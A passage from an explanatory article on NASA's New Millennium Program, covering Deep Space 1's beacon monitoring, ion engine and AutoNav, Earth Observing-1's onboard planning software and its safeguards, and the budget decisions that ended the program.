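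If engineers on the ground did need data, the spacecraft sent a summary with the most detail about periods when a measurement was outside its limits. Engineers usually set fixed limits, which have to be wide enough for everything the spacecraft does. The beacon software could also use adaptive limits. Engineers trained a statistical network on the ground with normal flight data to estimate how high and low each reading should be in different conditions, then sent the resulting formulas to the spacecraft. A temperature that was normal in one situation could then raise an alarm in another. The team aimed to catch 90% of urgent events with fixed limits but only 70% with adaptive ones.

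Rayman and colleagues reported that the beacon tones and summaries agreed well with predictions. In three tests the people receiving the tones did not know which ones to expect, and in a fourth the onboard software generated the tone. But the spacecraft sent tones only at scheduled times, for about 30 minutes, and the team never switched on the software that would have sent the urgent tone after a serious fault. The flight therefore tested the radio link better than it tested the spacecraft's ability to report a serious fault.

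Another obstacle was that the Deep Space Network books its antennas in advance and, in 1999, had no system for assigning one to a spacecraft on demand. A project could listen for tones between its normal contacts, but if it gave up those contacts, it had no guarantee of getting an antenna when a tone indicated that the spacecraft needed one.

The team still used the beacon idea after the star tracker failed. During short contacts, the spacecraft sent one tone if it was locked on to a star and another if it might need help. In July 2001 it lost its lock, and three days later operators detected the second tone. They had two days to prepare before the spacecraft next turned its main antenna to Earth, and they recovered it using about 1% of the remaining hydrazine.

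### Ion propulsion

In an ion engine, electrons strike xenon atoms and knock off other electrons, leaving the atoms positively charged. A voltage of up to 1,280 volts then accelerates the charged atoms out through two metal grids. The exhaust leaves roughly ten times faster than a chemical rocket's, so the engine needs much less propellant, but its thrust is tiny.

The first attempt to run the ion engine, on 10 November 1998, lasted four and a half minutes. Engineers believed a speck of contamination had short-circuited the grids. The engine did not restart that day. Two weeks of heating and cooling changed the gap between the grids, and the engine started normally on 24 November. All 34 starts after the first day succeeded.

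By the end of June 1999 the engine had run for 1,799 hours. It had used 11.4 kg of xenon and changed the spacecraft's speed by 699.6 m/s. Engineers measure an engine's economy by its specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a quantity of propellant can produce a thrust equal to its own weight on Earth. The spacecraft weighed 486.3 kg at launch and would have weighed 474.9 kg without the xenon it used, so the average was:

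699.6 ÷ (9.81 × ln(486.3 ÷ 474.9)) ≈ 3,000 seconds

This result is slightly too high because it ignores the hydrazine the spacecraft had also used. It fits the specific impulses that Rayman and colleagues gave for individual power levels, which ranged from 1,975 to 3,180 seconds. A chemical engine with a typical specific impulse of 300 seconds would have needed about 100 kg of propellant for the same change in speed. The ion engine's average thrust was about 0.05 newtons, roughly the weight of a sheet of paper.

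The ion engine's measured thrust was within 2% of predictions. The engine did not disturb radio communication, and the plasma instrument could study the solar wind while it was running. Ion propulsion had the strongest result of the three technologies because radio tracking could check the thrust independently and the engine ran long enough to show more than one success.

Rayman reported that by 1 September 2001 the engine had run for 580 days, used about 63.5 kg of xenon and provided a total velocity change of about 3.8 km/s. Some of that thrust only held the spacecraft steady, and the team later cancelled its effect by thrusting in the opposite direction. By the time the mission ended in December 2001, the engine had run for more than 16,000 hours.

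### Later use

AutoNav's next major test was Deep Impact, which hit Comet Tempel 1 with a 370 kg impactor on 4 July 2005 while a second spacecraft observed. Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott described the plan before the encounter in *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1*. Both spacecraft ran AutoNav for the last two hours before impact. It took a picture every 15 seconds and recalculated the path every minute, and on the impactor it also planned three course corrections. This was harder than the Borrelly flyby, where the software had only pointed the camera.

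Deep Impact reused AutoNav's methods for processing images, estimating the path and calculating corrections, but changed much of the rest of the system. Star trackers established where the cameras were pointing, so the pictures did not need to include stars. The software could adapt its brightness threshold to the target by setting it at 35% of the brightest pixel, which addressed one of the problems at Braille. The team also added software to choose a sunlit impact site that the flyby spacecraft could see. Success on Deep Space 1 could not show that the software would hit a comet, so the team had to test the new combination in simulations with different cameras, comet shapes and rotation periods.

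NASA's Dawn, launched in 2007, made greater use of ion propulsion. It carried three engines based on Deep Space 1's and used them to orbit the asteroid Vesta and then the dwarf planet Ceres. Dawn needed its engines to last much longer than Deep Space 1's had in its primary mission. The main evidence that they could was a ground test in which JPL ran Deep Space 1's spare engine for more than 30,000 hours. Psyche, launched towards a metal-rich asteroid in 2023, also uses xenon and solar power, but its Hall thrusters are a different design that accelerates the xenon without grids and had to be qualified separately.

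New Horizons, launched towards Pluto in 2006, also used the beacon idea, sending simple status tones during its long periods of hibernation. Its operators could schedule those contacts well in advance, so they did not need the on-demand access to antennas that Deep Space 1 had lacked.

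## What did the later missions add, and why was the program cancelled?

The program's longest test of autonomy took place on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in November 2000 to try out land-imaging instruments. From 2003, JPL added software that analysed the images on board and planned new observations in response. The team expected to run it until at least spring 2005, but it guided the satellite for more than 12 years. New Millennium had closed to new projects long before the software stopped running. NASA had moved most of the program's money elsewhere by February 2008, when the White House proposed phasing out the rest.

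### Flights, delays and cancellations

The second mission, Deep Space 2, failed. Its two small probes were supposed to hit Mars without parachutes in December 1999 and bury themselves in the soil. Neither sent a signal, so engineers had no measurements to show what had gone wrong.

In 2000 NASA refocused the program and renamed the Deep Space series "Space Technology". Two of the later projects flew on spacecraft built for other missions.

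| Project | What it was to test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 2 | Probes that penetrate Martian soil | Both probes failed in December 1999 |
| Earth Observing-1 | Land-imaging instruments, later autonomy software | Operated from 2000 to 2017 |
| Space Technology 5 | Three 25 kg satellites working as a group | Flew from March to June 2006 and took research-quality measurements |
| Space Technology 6 | Autonomy software, and a compass combining a star camera with tiny gyroscopes | Software ran on Earth Observing-1; compass launched on an Air Force satellite in December 2006 |
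| Space Technology 7 | Very weak thrusters for extremely precise control | Launched on Europe's LISA Pathfinder in December 2015 |
| Space Technology 8 | Solar array, boom, heat control and fault-tolerant computing | NASA cut it to a ground demonstration |
| Space Technology 9 | One of five concepts, including a solar sail and guided landing | Ended before flight |
| Earth Observing-2 | Laser measurement of winds | NASA cancelled it in 1998 |
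| Deep Space 4 (Champollion) | Landing on a comet | NASA cancelled it in 1999 |
| Space Technology 3 and Earth Observing-3 | A space interferometer, and an instrument for observing the atmosphere | NASA cancelled both before flight |

No New Millennium spacecraft launched between November 2000 and March 2006. According to the schedules in NASA's *FY 2008 Budget Estimates*, work on Space Technology 5 began in January 1999, more than seven years before its launch. Space Technology 7 launched more than 14 years after work on it began in April 2001.

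### How the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment worked

Earth Observing-1 recorded more than 20 gigabits per observation, and many of its images showed only clouds or a quiet volcano. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) was meant to recognise the interesting images and take more images of the same places. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes its three main parts: image classifiers, a planner called CASPER and an executive called SCL.

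The classifiers worked on images from Hyperion, an instrument that measures light at 220 wavelengths. ASE could use only about 4 million processor instructions per second, while a desktop computer of the time could run at least 500 times as many, so the classifiers used just 12 wavelengths and part of each image. Most applied simple rules. The cloud classifier compared brightness at six wavelengths with fixed thresholds, and the volcano classifier looked for the infrared signature of lava. Others separated snow, water, ice and land, or detected floods by comparing the area under water with that in an earlier image. Scientists first wrote these rules by hand. In later tests on the ground, classifiers trained by machine learning did about as well or better.

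The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 had planned one period at a time. CASPER instead kept a single plan and continually repaired it:

1. It looked for a conflict, such as two observations that together needed more power than the satellite had.
2. It chose a repair, such as moving or deleting one of them.
3. It checked the plan again and continued until no conflicts remained.

A week's observations involved about 7,800 activities. Planning them all in detail would have taken about 224 MB of memory, but CASPER had only 32 MB, so it kept most of the week in outline and worked out the details about six hours ahead. SCL then turned each activity into commands. Before sending a command, it checked that the satellite was in the right state and had enough power.

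### Safeguards

ASE ran on the data recorder's processor, not the one that controlled the spacecraft. The team also tried to enforce each safety rule at several levels. For example, an instrument could overheat if left on too long. Operators checked that every "on" command had an "off" command soon after it, and CASPER always planned the two together. SCL timed the instrument and could switch it off. If all these safeguards failed, the satellite's ordinary fault protection would shut the instrument down.

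These layers were not fully independent. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model of the spacecraft, so a mistake in the model could affect both CASPER and SCL. The original fault protection and the operators' review were more independent.

Each new software version typically went through about 100 tests of the whole system on workstations, then further tests on more realistic testbeds. CASPER used a data packet of at most 248 bytes to record its repairs and any unexpected changes in the spacecraft's state, so engineers could replay its decisions on the ground.

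### From a volcano to a new plan

ASE first detected volcanic activity on 7 May 2004, at Mount Erebus in Antarctica, according to NASA Earth Observatory. Hyperion took an image of the volcano, and the heat classifier found hot pixels at the summit. The software then created a new goal to observe Erebus again.

To meet a goal like this, CASPER had to find the next suitable pass over the volcano and make room for turning the satellite, preparing the instrument and storing the data. SCL carried out the new plan, and the satellite observed Erebus again several hours later. Scientists examined the data and confirmed that the heat was real. Without such a system, it could take months to learn that a remote volcano was active, according to JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano*.

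Erebus was a favourable target because it has a lava lake, which gave the team good reason to expect heat, and is so far south that the satellite passed over it much more often than over places near the equator. The observation showed that the whole chain worked on a real volcano, but not how often the classifier would miss a weaker eruption or raise a false alarm.

### Measured gains

The team declared ASE fully validated in May 2004, after 20 experiments that tested each of four capabilities five times: planning and taking an image, sending data to the ground, editing data on board, and taking a second image in response to the first. This was a stricter test than the Remote Agent's, which could meet an objective by performing a task once. Still, software that failed one time in five would pass all five runs about a third of the time.

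The later record is much better evidence. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006) reported in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* that ASE had made more than 4,000 further observations by 2006. It had also completed more than 400 cycles in which it analysed an image and ordered another observation itself. Most of its work was therefore planning and carrying out requests from the ground.

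Sherwood and colleagues reported that the mission's science return, measured as events captured per megabyte sent to the ground, rose more than a hundredfold. The satellite sent less data for each event, rather than finding 100 times as many events. Volcanic activity typically filled only 5 to 30 of an image's roughly 260,000 pixels, so sending just those pixels at the most useful wavelengths could reduce the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The measure is useful for a distant spacecraft with a slow radio link, but it doesn't account for the value of the discarded data, which might have interested scientists studying something else.

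Automating work both on the ground and on the satellite reportedly saved $1 million a year in operating costs. Previously, staff chose targets at a weekly meeting and scheduled manoeuvres and downlinks by hand, and responding to something in an image could take days. ASPEN, the ground version of CASPER, took over much of this scheduling, while the onboard software took over detailed planning and replanning.

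### How the experiment became routine

The satellite had finished its primary mission and exceeded its original goals before ASE arrived, so NASA had less to lose. The team also gave the software control gradually:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Detect clouds on board |
| July 2003 | Carry out CASPER plans made on the ground |
| October 2003 | Take a calibration image and send it down autonomously |
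| January–February 2004 | Take science images autonomously |
| April 2004 | Analyse images and order new observations |
| September 2004 | Operate for 100 hours |

By 2006 ASE had been running full-time for several months as the main planning and control system. People still ranked the scientific targets, sent updated orbit information and designed the manoeuvres that maintained the orbit.

Sherwood and colleagues saw a risk that scientists would not use the software even if it worked. They paid several scientists to help develop and operate it, partly so that they would recommend it to others. They also ran many more tests than validation required. The lower operating cost presumably helped too, since it benefited the satellite's managers immediately.

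The team then connected Earth Observing-1 to other satellites and to sensors on the ground so that their alerts could trigger observations. In January 2017 a fissure opened at Erta Ale, a volcano in Ethiopia. By the time volcanologists asked for images, ASE had already taken them in response to an alert from another satellite, according to JPL's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*.

### Who ended the program?

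In February 2007 NASA still planned to spend $257 million on New Millennium from 2009 to 2012, though it had just delayed Space Technology 9 and later missions by about two years. A year later, NASA's *Fiscal Year 2009 Budget Estimates* included only $7.6 million for the same four years. About $39 million of the difference came from moving overhead to another account, and almost all the rest was cut from the program.

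NASA said its science directorate had changed its priorities and was moving the money for future New Millennium missions to other areas. It did not say that the program had performed badly. The remaining money would cover closing costs and unforeseen expenses, while work on Space Technology 7 continued.

That criticism came from the White House. *Major Savings and Reforms in the President's 2009 Budget* (2008) lists New Millennium as a reduction rather than a termination, but states that the aim was to phase it out in 2011. The stated reason was that "only a few" of its technologies had flown on NASA missions. The budget's NASA chapter, *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, cites the program's "limited results".

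The White House put the reduction at $54 million, from $58 million in 2008 to $4 million in 2009. NASA's figures are $40.8 million for 2007, $25.8 million for 2008 and $4.3 million for 2009, so the fall in the last year was only $21.5 million. The two sets of figures probably start from different versions of the 2008 budget. NASA had originally requested $66.2 million for 2008:

- Removing $7.8 million of overhead leaves $58.4 million, which matches the White House's starting point.
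- Removing a further $32.5 million that NASA cut from the program's work leaves $25.9 million, which matches NASA's figure apart from rounding.

Neither document explains the mismatch, but the arithmetic suggests that the White House counted $32.5 million as a future saving when NASA had already moved that money.

The decision to end the New Millennium Program began within NASA, and NASA and the White House had set out the cut before Congress considered the 2009 budget. Some accounts say that the 110th Congress eliminated the program's funding from that budget, but it passed only temporary funding for NASA for 2009. The 111th Congress passed the full-year law in March 2009, and Congress did not reverse the cut.

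### Were the results limited?

The White House had a reasonable case that New Millennium flew too few missions. The program had cancelled about as many projects as it had flown, and it had gone more than five years without a launch. Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 together had cost more than $250 million. By early 2008, the clearest examples of later missions using the program's technology were AutoNav on Deep Impact and ion propulsion on Dawn.

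But the White House did not say how many technologies it had counted, or how many would have been enough. A simple count also gives an engine that made a mission like Dawn practical the same weight as a minor component. NASA had aimed the program at missions 5 to 15 years away, and Space Technology 5 and the new compass had flown less than two years before the White House judged it. One important success came later, when Landsat 8, launched in 2013, used an imaging approach that Earth Observing-1 had demonstrated.

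The cuts also limited the results. An independent review recommended in August 2006 that Space Technology 8 go ahead, but NASA then stopped developing the mission's four technologies at readiness level 6, one level short of a test in space. The program's slowness was a stronger criticism than its adoption rate, because a project manager cannot wait seven years for a test flight.

The White House also wanted technology work to be "more closely tied to mission requirements". NASA had said a year earlier that the program already based its needs on the science directorate's planning. But missions had no obligation to use a technology after it was tested, and ASE's developers had to work hard to find later users.

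### What took its place

The White House promised that the savings would support more effective work on satellite technology and instruments. But NASA's tables for 2009 show decreases in its two main science technology budgets, from $47.3 million to $46.1 million for Earth science technology and from $84.8 million to $64.9 million for planetary technology. In 2011 the National Academies' survey of planetary science recommended that NASA rebuild its technology program, protect its funding and give it 6 to 8% of the planetary science budget.

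In 2013, NASA set up a separate space technology directorate with its own demonstration missions. Other tests flew on small satellites or used spacecraft that had finished their main work. For example, ASE's developers adapted its image analysis to find clouds and dust devils in pictures from the Mars Exploration Rovers, which were already on Mars. Only about 10 to 25% of the images from earlier cloud searches had contained clouds, so filtering images on board could save much of the radio link's capacity.

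CASPER's methods also continued on IPEX, a small satellite whose onboard planner ran its payload for a year, according to *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020). Speed remained a weakness. ASE took about an hour to analyse an image and respond, as Chien, Knight and colleagues (2015) noted, and by then a satellite in low orbit is far from the area it imaged. A later JPL project, Dynamic Targeting, lets a satellite look ahead along its orbit and choose where to point before it arrives. The first flight test aimed only to avoid clouds, according to *Orbital Recon Use of AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025).

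### Planning on Mars

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 and received an onboard planner in late 2023. The planner's developers reported in 2026 that it had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Operators have to allow generous time and power for each activity because they cannot predict exactly how much it will need. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations* described a plan for the software to use any time and power left at the end of the Martian day for extra measurements.

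This is good evidence that onboard planning can benefit a major planetary mission, but weaker evidence for New Millennium's influence. The 2020 paper presents IPEX as an extension of the work on CASPER but does not describe Perseverance's planner that way. The rover also received its planner more than 19 years after ASE was validated, so any influence was slow.

Planetary missions still give software much less authority than the Remote Agent's designers had hoped. *Space AI* (2025) describes the usual approach as "conservative autonomy", in which software chooses targets or adjusts measurements within limits people have approved. For instance, AEGIS lets Mars rovers pick rocks to study according to scientists' priorities. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) argued for more autonomy, citing lower operating costs and better use of the Deep Space Network,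 two of the benefits NASA had sought from Deep Space 1.

As of late 2026, no deep-space mission had routinely let software plan, operate and diagnose a whole spacecraft for months at a time. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) still uses the Remote Agent as its example of a system that combines those three functions.
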